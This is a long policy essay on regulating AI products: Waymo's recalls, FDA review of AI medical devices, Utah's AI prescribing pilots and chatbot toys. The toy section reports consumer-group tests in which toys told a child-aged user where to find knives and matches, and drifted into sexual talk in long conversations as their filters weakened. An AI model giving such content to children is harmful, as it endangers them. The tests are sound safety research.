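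Miles driven are a poor substitute for encounters with school buses, because a car can drive all summer without meeting one. NHTSA seems to have recognised this. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before Waymo filed the recall, it asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for video of each incident, the reasons for the car's decisions, and the role of remote assistance, a month before the wrong answer in Austin.

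In the same letter, the regulator demanded details of every relevant design change since March 2020 and any planned for the next 120 days. A developer that updates its software every few weeks may replace a version before anyone has gathered enough evidence about it. Evidence from the old version is still useful if the developer can show that the new one handles buses in the same way. That may be hard to show, because the school bus fault came from a change to how the cars predict the behavior of other road users in general. The release that repaired the fault also included other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, which makes the effect of the repair hard to isolate.

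Engineers can use simulation to replay a recorded incident thousands of times with small variations, and they can check whether the simulation is realistic by staging tests with a real bus. Neither method would have revealed the remote assistant's mistake unless the test included the assistant, so testing needs to cover the whole service, including the people who advise the cars.

### Closed freeway lanes

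Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 and has since had to recall its software twice for similar behaviour on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and resumed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo wrote that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It recalled 3,871 vehicles and by 29 June had updated all those able to drive without a person.

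Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Wilkins (2026) adds in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, so the last three incidents came after another attempted fix.

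Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives an earlier date, 5 November, for three cars entering a closure on US Route 101, which would put the incident a day before the update. The later date is more likely because it matches the accounts of the recall filing, and because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places the incident in the previous week.

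In the same week, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

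Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes. It had no final remedy, and the cars are staying off freeways for now. The other concerned police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but the officer was then temporarily obstructed. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet, which Rivers puts at 4,488 vehicles.

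A flooded road caused a similar problem earlier in the year. When Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis in May, it had already tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and changed its maps. But it had no permanent remedy, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing one. In a letter about driverless vehicles generally, NHTSA also complained that they had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

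A restriction on where or when the cars drive is much easier to check than a software repair. A car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, and trip records will show whether it stayed off. The Austin school district had asked for a restriction of this kind, covering the start and end of the school day. The Waymo car that passed the bus in January did so at 7:55 in the morning. Waymo would have lost some fares, but checking whether the restriction worked would not have required 30,000 encounters with school buses.

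### Whether a safer driver can be defective

Waymo generally answers criticism by citing its crash record. In June 2026 it claimed a 13-fold reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death compared with human drivers, over more than 170 million miles, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. That is about 92% fewer such crashes. By September the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, as Rivers notes.

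Waymo publishes comparisons of its crashes per mile, which it must report to NHTSA, with an estimate for human drivers in the areas where it operates. The estimate comes from police crash reports and traffic data, adjusted for unreported crashes and for the streets where Waymo drives most. The method is reasonable, and errors in the adjustments alone are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one Waymo claims. But Waymo makes the comparison itself. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the result does not show how the robotaxis compare with a sober driver in a new car.

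The figures also provide little evidence about deaths. American drivers as a whole have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles, so one would expect only about two in 170 million miles, too few for a confident comparison. The evidence on freeway driving is weak too, because Waymo had driven most of those miles before it offered freeway rides to the public. And because the figures count only crashes, they leave out cases where a car passes a school bus while children are getting off and happens to hit nobody.

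Some legal scholars, including Mark Geistfeld and Gerhard Wagner, have proposed judging automated systems by their average performance. An automated car will sometimes crash where an attentive person would not have, and will avoid other crashes that a person would have caused. If courts look only at the crash in front of them, the maker pays for the crashes its cars cause, with no allowance for those they prevent. Cars that would save lives might then cost more and spread more slowly. The Austin incident supports this argument somewhat, because besides the Waymo, five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus that morning, according to the NTSB.

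The reply is that a known failure the maker can correct is still a defect, even if the product is good on average. Airbags have saved many thousands of lives, but Takata's were still defective because some exploded and sprayed metal at the car's occupants. A good average can also hide a serious fault. Suppose human drivers would seriously injure 20 people over a certain distance and a robotaxi fleet would injure two. If a fault around school buses adds one injured child, the fleet still injures 85% fewer people than human drivers would, but the fault causes a third of the fleet's serious injuries.

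The Hand formula supports the reply, because it weighs a precaution only against the harm the precaution would prevent. It does not include the human driver's risk. If an inexpensive change would stop the car from passing school buses, the case for making it is just as strong whether the car is otherwise ten times safer than a human driver or only slightly safer. The alternative-design test from the Tesla case works much the same way.

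Waymo seems to have accepted something like this in practice. Before deciding on the school bus recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and the company recalled the software anyway.

The comparison with human drivers matters more when a regulator decides whether the cars should be on the road at all. If NHTSA grounded the whole fleet until its cars never passed a stopped school bus, many passengers would travel with human drivers instead. More people would then be hurt, if Waymo's figures are roughly right. Average performance may also be the fairest standard for crashes that nobody could have foreseen or knows how to prevent.

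The reply assumes that the fault is correctable, but a year after the school bus fix, it is not clear that Waymo knows how to remove the behaviour completely. It also had no final remedy for closed lanes when it filed that recall. Even without a complete fix, a maker can nearly always keep its cars off certain roads, or off all roads at certain hours. A design includes the conditions in which the product operates, so this restriction is an alternative that the maker could have to address if it argued that no better design exists. A court or regulator should weigh the lost rides, and perhaps the extra crashes by human drivers, against the danger that the restriction would prevent.

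### Permission before driving

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so Waymo did not need federal approval of its driving software. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights but include no test of how well software drives. The space on the recall form for any federal standard that the product violates is blank in both the school bus report and the freeway report of July 2026. NHTSA therefore has to rely on its power over defects.

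California also regulates Waymo through a permit, and the DMV imposed its freeway ban by modifying that permit, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV acted within about a week of the incidents on Route 101, whichever date is right, while NHTSA opened its query into the school bus remedy almost a year after Waymo completed it. KQED reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. Under the permit, then, the company has to prove that it fixed the problem, whereas in a recall query the regulator has to find out whether the remedy failed.

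Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving before it is used as one, and a company to take responsibility for how it drives. The Act's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. The vehicle must also be able to drive legally, with an acceptably low risk of traffic offences. Passing a stopped school bus in America would count against a robotaxi under such a test even if nobody was hurt. The full system is not yet in place. In June 2025 the government set a target of the second half of 2027 for introducing it, with permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026. Waymo plans to operate in London.

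Many countries in Europe and Asia, but not the United States, apply United Nations rules that also require approval before sale. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision, and forbids them to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with a vote planned for June 2026.

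Approval would not necessarily have caught the school bus fault. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, and an update introduced the fault the following month. An authority would have had to examine that update to find the fault, because the earlier software did not have it. A separate UN rule, Regulation 156, partly addresses this by requiring carmakers to check whether an update affects anything covered by the original approval and, if it does, to go back to the authority.

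Examining every update before release would delay safety corrections. Waymo began installing its school bus correction six days after deciding to release it. A three-month review would have left the faulty software on the road until about the end of January, unless the authority had also restricted the cars. A better rule might let developers install urgent safety corrections at once and submit the evidence afterwards, while requiring review of changes that affect how the car predicts or responds to other road users. Medical device regulators have tried another approach, approving certain planned changes in advance.

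## AI in medical devices

Software for reading X-rays, unlike driving software, generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a company can sell it in the United States. By December 2025 the agency had authorised 1,357 devices that use AI. Few AI systems face a stricter product safety regime. But a device can do well in its developer's tests and then miss more cases, or raise more false alarms, once a hospital starts using it.

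### How the FDA clears AI devices

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes three routes to market. Premarket approval is the strictest and usually applies to devices that could seriously injure a patient. The maker has to show, normally with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The 510(k) route is for devices that resemble one already on the market, known as the predicate. The maker has to show that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate and is as safe and effective.

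Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval. Most AI devices qualify for 510(k) because they pose a moderate risk. They typically help a doctor interpret a scan rather than treat patients. Once one company has taken a new kind of device through De Novo, its competitors can use that device as their predicate, and the predicate need not contain AI. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices without AI.

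A 510(k) application often needs no test on new patients. Many makers instead run the software on stored scans for which doctors already know the diagnosis. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 8.6% of orthopaedic devices had a formal clinical trial, 68.6% had an analysis of past cases, and 22.8% had no clinical testing. Stored images may be enough evidence for software that measures the angle of a joint. They are less convincing for software that influences treatment, because they do not show how doctors will respond to its advice.

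There is little evidence that these devices improve patient outcomes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked only 34 of the authorised devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials measured outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. The trial count is probably too low, because it relied on registration numbers in the FDA's public summaries, which leave a lot out. Lin and colleagues searched for each device by name and found peer-reviewed research on 272 of the 691 they studied, but only three of the 691 had summaries that reported patient outcomes.

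### From the test set to the hospital

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that a developer used to train and test a system and the data the system meets in use. A hospital may have a different scanner, for example, or patients in whom the disease is less advanced. The effect on patients depends on three numbers. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags. Specificity (Sp) is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly leaves alone. Prevalence (p) is the share of all patients who have the disease. Among 1,000 patients:

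missed cases = 1,000 × p × (1 − Se)

false alarms = 1,000 × (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Suppose a tool for detecting a lung disease has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, measured on a test set in which 10% of patients have the disease. One hospital uses it with a different scanner, which lowers its sensitivity to 75%. A screening clinic uses it on people without symptoms, 1% of whom have the disease.

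| Setting | People with the disease | Missed cases | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 100 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| Hospital with a different scanner | 100 | 25 | 90 | 45% |
| Screening clinic | 10 | 1 | 99 | 8% |

At the hospital, missed cases rise from 10 to 25, but staff may not notice because a missed case produces no alarm and the number of false alarms stays the same. At the clinic, the software is as accurate as before, but 11 of every 12 alarms are false, so staff may start to ignore them.

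A small test cannot rule out that software misses many cases of a disease. Among the FDA summaries that gave a sample size, Lin and colleagues found a median of 300 participants. If 10% of 300 participants had the disease, the test would include only 30 cases. Software that found 27 of them would have a measured sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 98%. Developers can narrow the interval by adding more cases to the test set, but the disease is then more common in the test than in practice, which makes it easier to overlook how many positive results will be false.

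The best-known example, now mainly of historical interest, is a model from the medical records company Epic that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When University of Michigan researchers tested it in 2021, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of hospital stays, so per 1,000 stays the model caught about 23 of 70 cases and raised more than 150 false alarms. The reasons included both distribution shift and a difference in how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis.

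Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The original model had not gone through FDA review, but in 2022 the FDA said it regarded software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device. In 2024 it used the De Novo route to authorise Prenosis's AI tool for diagnosing sepsis.

### Recalls and missing validation

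Recalls give some indication of how devices perform after clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls, of which 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. The risk of a first recall was highest in the year after clearance, when about 3.4% of devices were recalled, compared with another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two years after that.

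The researchers also recorded whether the FDA's summary for each device reported any clinical validation, either in a trial or on existing patient data. After adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Because recalls are uncommon, this means these devices were between two and three times as likely to be recalled.

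The analysis does not show that validation would have prevented the recalls, because it did not adjust for whether a product was software alone or a large machine. A new CT scanner with an AI feature may need no clinical study because it resembles the previous scanner, and it has many more parts that can fail than software alone. Lin and colleagues list recalls for low batteries, a probe handle that could crack, and lubricating grease that spoiled head scans. They attributed 75% of recalls to software, but many of these involved ordinary faults, such as lost scans or a machine that would not start, with no sign that a trained model had made a mistake.

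Lee and colleagues propose requiring tests on new patients, or granting clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second option seems sensible even if hardware turns out to explain part of the link with validation, because it lets a device reach patients early but still requires the maker to show that it works.

### What injury reports can show

Doctors, patients and manufacturers also send the FDA reports of malfunctions and injuries. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation of these reports. Its main example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in roughly the device's first three years on the market. After the company Acclarent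 added machine learning to the device in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between any injury and TruDi or its AI.

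The reports cannot establish whether the change made the TruDi system less safe. A report shows that a device was in use when something went wrong, but the cause could have been the surgeon or the patient's anatomy. Several reports may describe the same incident, and many lack detail. The FDA also cannot tell from the reports how many operations went well. TruDi reports per year rose about ninefold after the change, but if surgeons also used the system about nine times as often, the number of reports per operation stayed the same.

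Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, and at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The true number of AI errors could be lower, because some of those problems did not involve AI, or higher, because a doctor who trusts software to read a scan may never learn that it missed a tumour. Only the device's maker may be able to tell whether the AI made an error. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms and concluded that the device had missed only one, but it declined to explain each case fully.

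### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial can show whether an AI system caused a difference in patients' results, which injury reports alone cannot. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Because the women were assigned at random, differences between patients are unlikely to explain a difference in results.

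Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI found 338 cancers at screening, and another 82 were diagnosed before the next screening was due. The figures for the control group were 262 and 93. Sensitivity was therefore 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were no more common. Earlier results had shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

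The trial gives good evidence that one radiologist using this system can safely read most scans without a second reader, at least in Swedish screening. Most AI devices have much weaker evidence behind them. The trial does not show that AI saves lives, however. The researchers found 76 more cancers at screening, but some of these may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. They found only 11 fewer cancers between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance.

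Such evidence takes years to collect, and a developer may update the software in the meantime. The trial began enrolling women in 2021.

### Approving updates in advance

A maker that changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply to the FDA again. Congress created an exception in 2022. A maker may now submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, make the listed changes later without asking again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a set of training slides, explains the three parts of a plan:

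- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the new version and releasing it, including the scores that it has to reach;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers in patients given an imaging drug. The plan allows the maker to speed up the software as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. The maker retrains the software, finds it 20% faster and equally accurate, and can release it without a new application. To release a version for a different dose of the drug, the maker has to apply again, because the plan did not mention doses.

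A plan cannot cover changes to the device's intended use or changes too vague to test. A maker generally has to apply again to alter the plan itself. The rules also guard against gradual drift by requiring a competitor that uses the device as its predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one updated under the plan.

A similar plan could have required Waymo to run a fixed set of tests before the update that caused its school bus fault. But a plan cannot help when the software stays the same and the patients or scanners change. The maker or the hospital has to monitor results to detect those changes.

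### Utah's staged release

Utah is testing a way to release an AI system before anyone has strong evidence about it. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a state-approved pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. From then on, physicians check only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

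The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets out the pilot's terms. It relaxes certain state rules for 12 months but leaves federal law in force. Nolla may not disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output, and it needs written approval to change the agreed methods or safety protocols.

The early stages can detect only fairly common errors. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, since most mistakes would be minor and reversible, but it would not be for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. The restricted list of treatments is therefore probably a more important safeguard than the physicians' review.

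An earlier Utah pilot involves more dangerous drugs. An AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 medicines for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician has to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which physicians review a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately makes sense, because a good record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence that the system will handle antidepressants well.

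Both pilots loosen review gradually, but this protects patients only if errors can delay or reverse the loosening. The physicians also have to keep checking prescriptions carefully after approving a long run of correct ones, which Tesla's experience suggests is hard.

### Clinical software outside the device rules

Some clinical software does not need FDA clearance. A 2016 statute excludes software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions, so software that advises patients directly does not qualify. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that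 they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026, the FDA loosened its interpretation of the device rules and said it would no longer enforce them against software that gives a health professional a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the FDA's other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA leaves developers to judge when a single recommendation is appropriate. Software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a diagnosis may benefit from the change, but software that examines the scan itself will not. National Law Review adds that the FDA made the change without asking for public comment, and that it also relaxed its policy on wellness products that measure things like blood pressure.

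These exemptions rely on professionals to check recommendations when they can, but a busy doctor may not. An exemption is easier to defend for a tool that points to the relevant page of a guideline, which a doctor can read in a minute, than for one that weighs hundreds of entries in a patient's record.

Models that hospitals build for their own use are also difficult to regulate. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models developed in academic medical centres. Gottlieb thinks these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices.

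### An FDA for general-purpose AI

The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms" in 2017, and others have since suggested similar regimes for the most capable AI models. The main attraction is that developers would have to produce evidence before exposing the public to danger. Change control plans show that approval before sale can allow for software that changes. The number of authorised medical devices suggests that such a regime need not stop companies from bringing AI to market.

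The main difficulty in applying the FDA's approach to general-purpose AI is that the FDA judges a device for a stated use. It can ask how many cancers a mammography system misses, but it has no equivalent question for a model that writes code, drafts contracts and gives medical advice. In a 2024 paper on approval regulation for AI, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that the product is hard to define and that regulators know too little about the possible harms.

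The FDA has avoided judging general models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device maker would have to evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model underneath it. The model's developer could voluntarily file information about the model with the FDA. The discussion paper would grade risk by how independently the software acts and how serious a wrong output would be.

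*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes another idea in the paper, which is to assess such devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. A device would first pass tests of its knowledge and safety, then prove itself on real cases or under supervision. The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the FDA has been reluctant to do so in the past.

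None of this is policy yet. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Anyone who based rules for general-purpose AI on the FDA's regime would therefore be copying a regime that the FDA has not yet tried on the same technology.

Requiring approval also has drawbacks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly designed rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Swedish results support part of this argument, since delaying a system that finds more cancers could do harm. But a trial was needed to learn which system deserved to be released quickly.

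A regulator of general-purpose AI would probably also come under pressure to create its own version of 510(k). Developers release new models every few months, and the regulator would be tempted to clear each one because it resembles the last. After ten such steps, a model could be very different from the only one anyone had examined thoroughly. Checking each model properly would take expert staff, whom even the FDA has struggled to keep. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its key units left or lost their jobs in early 2025.

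The FDA's approach therefore seems worth copying for products with a stated use and a measurable result, such as an AI system that prescribes drugs, but it does not suit a general model as a whole. A more modest rule would help there, requiring the model's developer to tell companies that build on the model how it performs and to warn them before changing it. Otherwise a device maker could test its product thoroughly and then find that a supplier had replaced the model inside it, as happened to users of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither measure would protect someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a rash, because no company has marketed that chatbot as a medical device.

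## Toys that talk through a language model

Some toys now have a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which composes a reply to whatever the child says. A consumer group found that some of these toys would talk about sex or explain where to find knives. In the United States, most AI medical devices need the FDA's permission before sale, but AI toys do not need permission from anyone. An outside laboratory tests toys for hazards such as small parts, sharp edges and lead, but not for what they say, and the company then certifies that the toy complies.

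### PIRG's tests

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, publishes a survey of dangerous toys every year. For the survey *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with AI chatbots. One could not stay online long enough to be tested. The others were Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio for ages 3 to 12 (no relation to xAI's model); and Miko 3, a small wheeled robot for ages 5 to 10.

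Adult researchers talked to the toys, with the user's age set to five on Grok and Miko 3 (Kumma had no age setting). They asked about dangerous household objects and about sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

Grok refused most questions about dangerous objects but said where to look for plastic bags. Miko 3 said where to find plastic bags and matches. Kumma gave likely places for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising the child to ask an adult. All three mostly deflected questions about sex in short exchanges, but in long ones Kumma discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones itself. Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o model by default, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

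Kumma's owner could also switch to a different model. When running a model from the French company Mistral, the bear gave an especially detailed explanation of how to light a match. A test of the default model alone would not have covered how the toy behaved with other models.

These tests cannot show how often a child would hear such things, because the researchers were trying to provoke the toys, thought a child was unlikely to ask the sexual questions in the same way, and got different answers from one attempt to the next. But the comparison between toys is informative. Miko 3 retained almost nothing from one question to the next, which made it less engaging but gave conversations little chance to escalate. This limitation worked as a safeguard, though its maker may not have intended it.

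Another group, Common Sense Media, found in January 2026 that more than a quarter of AI toys' responses were unsuitable for children, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026). That figure also depends on what the testers asked.

### A year later

FoloToy suspended sales after the 2025 report and changed the bear after an internal safety audit (Combs, 2025). OpenAI told NPR that it had suspended FoloToy's access for violating its policies (Michigan Public, 2025).

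*AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) describes PIRG's 2026 tests of seven toys. This time, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. A panda from GoLabs and a bunny from Alilo gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items, and their filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, had also failed PIRG's tests in 2025. Alilo said afterwards that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review".

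Kumma's improvement suggests that a small company can largely fix the problem. But it is unclear who fixed it, because FoloToy may have written better instructions or the bear may be using a better model.

Retailers acted faster than regulators. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled toys that PIRG had flagged. On 23 November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* that by early December Amazon had removed most of the chatbot toys aimed at children, but eBay had not.

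Amazon now requires brands that sell AI toys to get its approval first and to meet extra safety and privacy requirements. The campaign group Fairplay said that some toys had slipped through and that it was unclear how the approvals would work (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Approval therefore comes from a retailer, under criteria that parents and rival makers cannot examine.

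### Who made the unsafe product

FoloToy sold the bear, chose its model and wrote its instructions. OpenAI supplied the model that produced the conversation. Each could say that the other was better placed to prevent the harm.

OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models, but it lets other companies use them in toys. When Murray and colleagues asked about this, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require those companies to "keep minors safe". It also said it offers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Its monitoring does not seem to have caught Kumma, since the suspension came only after PIRG's report.

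In March 2026 PIRG tested how model suppliers screen new customers. Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

The case for holding the toy company responsible is that it knows who will use the product. A general model needs to be able to tell a cook how to store knives, but the same answer is dangerous when it comes from a toy bear made for three-year-olds. The toy company also controls what the toy remembers, how long it will talk, and which subjects it refuses.

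The main argument for putting some of the duty on the supplier is cost. Suppose 200 toy companies use the same model, and each would have to spend $30,000 building a filter for children, for a total of $6 million. If the supplier instead built one filter for $1 million, and each company spent $5,000 checking that it worked in its own toy, the total would be $2 million. The supplier can also cut off a dangerous toy's access to the model in every home at once, even if the maker is a small company abroad that ignores regulators.

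It would be sensible to hold the toy company responsible for the finished toy and to require the model supplier to ask whether a product is for children. If it is, the supplier would have to refuse access or insist on suitable safeguards. Anyone can open an account, as PIRG did, to check whether the supplier asks. A toy company might lie, but it would then find it harder to blame the model.

Existing product law places most obligations on the toy company. EU law generally treats the company that sells a product under its own name as the manufacturer, even if someone else designed or built it. Unless another law applies, the model supplier's obligations depend largely on its contracts.

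### What American law covers

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can set safety standards, ban hazardous products and seek recalls. Congress made an industry standard for toys, ASTM F963, mandatory. The standard limits how loud a toy may be but does not restrict the content of its speech.

For a hazard that no standard covers, the CPSC generally has to show that a defect creates a "substantial risk of injury to the public". The statute defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. Advice on lighting a match could create such a risk, because a child who follows it may get burned. The CPSC would still have to persuade a court that a toy's words can be a defect. Sexual conversation is harder to fit under the definition, because the likely harm is psychological and the agency has concentrated on physical injuries. When the agency asked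 for comments on internet-connected products in 2018, it said that it did not consider privacy and data security to be hazards for it to address.

The statute covers "articles" and their component parts, so it clearly covers a teddy bear with software inside it. It less clearly covers a model that the supplier provides as a service from a distant server. The CPSC's powers are also slow to use, because it normally must hold a hearing before ordering a recall. Murray and colleagues note that virtually all toy recalls are voluntary. The CPSC does not appear to have recalled any AI toy because of what the toy said.

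The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, may have an easier route. In a March 2026 letter, senators urged it to act against sellers of AI toys and complained of educational claims made without evidence (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The FTC is well placed to act on false promises. The Ropet robotic pet, for example, took photos of a PIRG researcher in a mode that its maker said would prevent this. But FoloToy's website did not claim robust safeguards, so a deception case against the company would have been difficult, and the FTC would have had to argue instead that selling the bear was unfair.

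### What European law covers

Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, companies may sell only products that present no risk, or only minimal and acceptable risks, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. A child may well talk to a favourite toy for an hour, so a maker that tests only short exchanges has not tested foreseeable use.

The Regulation's preamble adopts the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being, and mentions the risks that connected products pose to children's mental health. A preamble guides interpretation but does not create duties by itself. The main text contains the duty to consider a product's ability to learn. For a toy like Kumma, that duty should cover what the toy remembers about a child and how it behaves after a change of language model.

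Toys have their own EU law, and the General Product Safety Regulation applies to them only for risks that law does not cover. The current toy law, a 2009 directive, requires that toys not endanger children's health, but its detailed requirements concern hazards such as chemicals, flammability and small parts. A regulator could therefore use the Regulation against a toy that harms children psychologically, though a manufacturer might argue that the directive already covers health.

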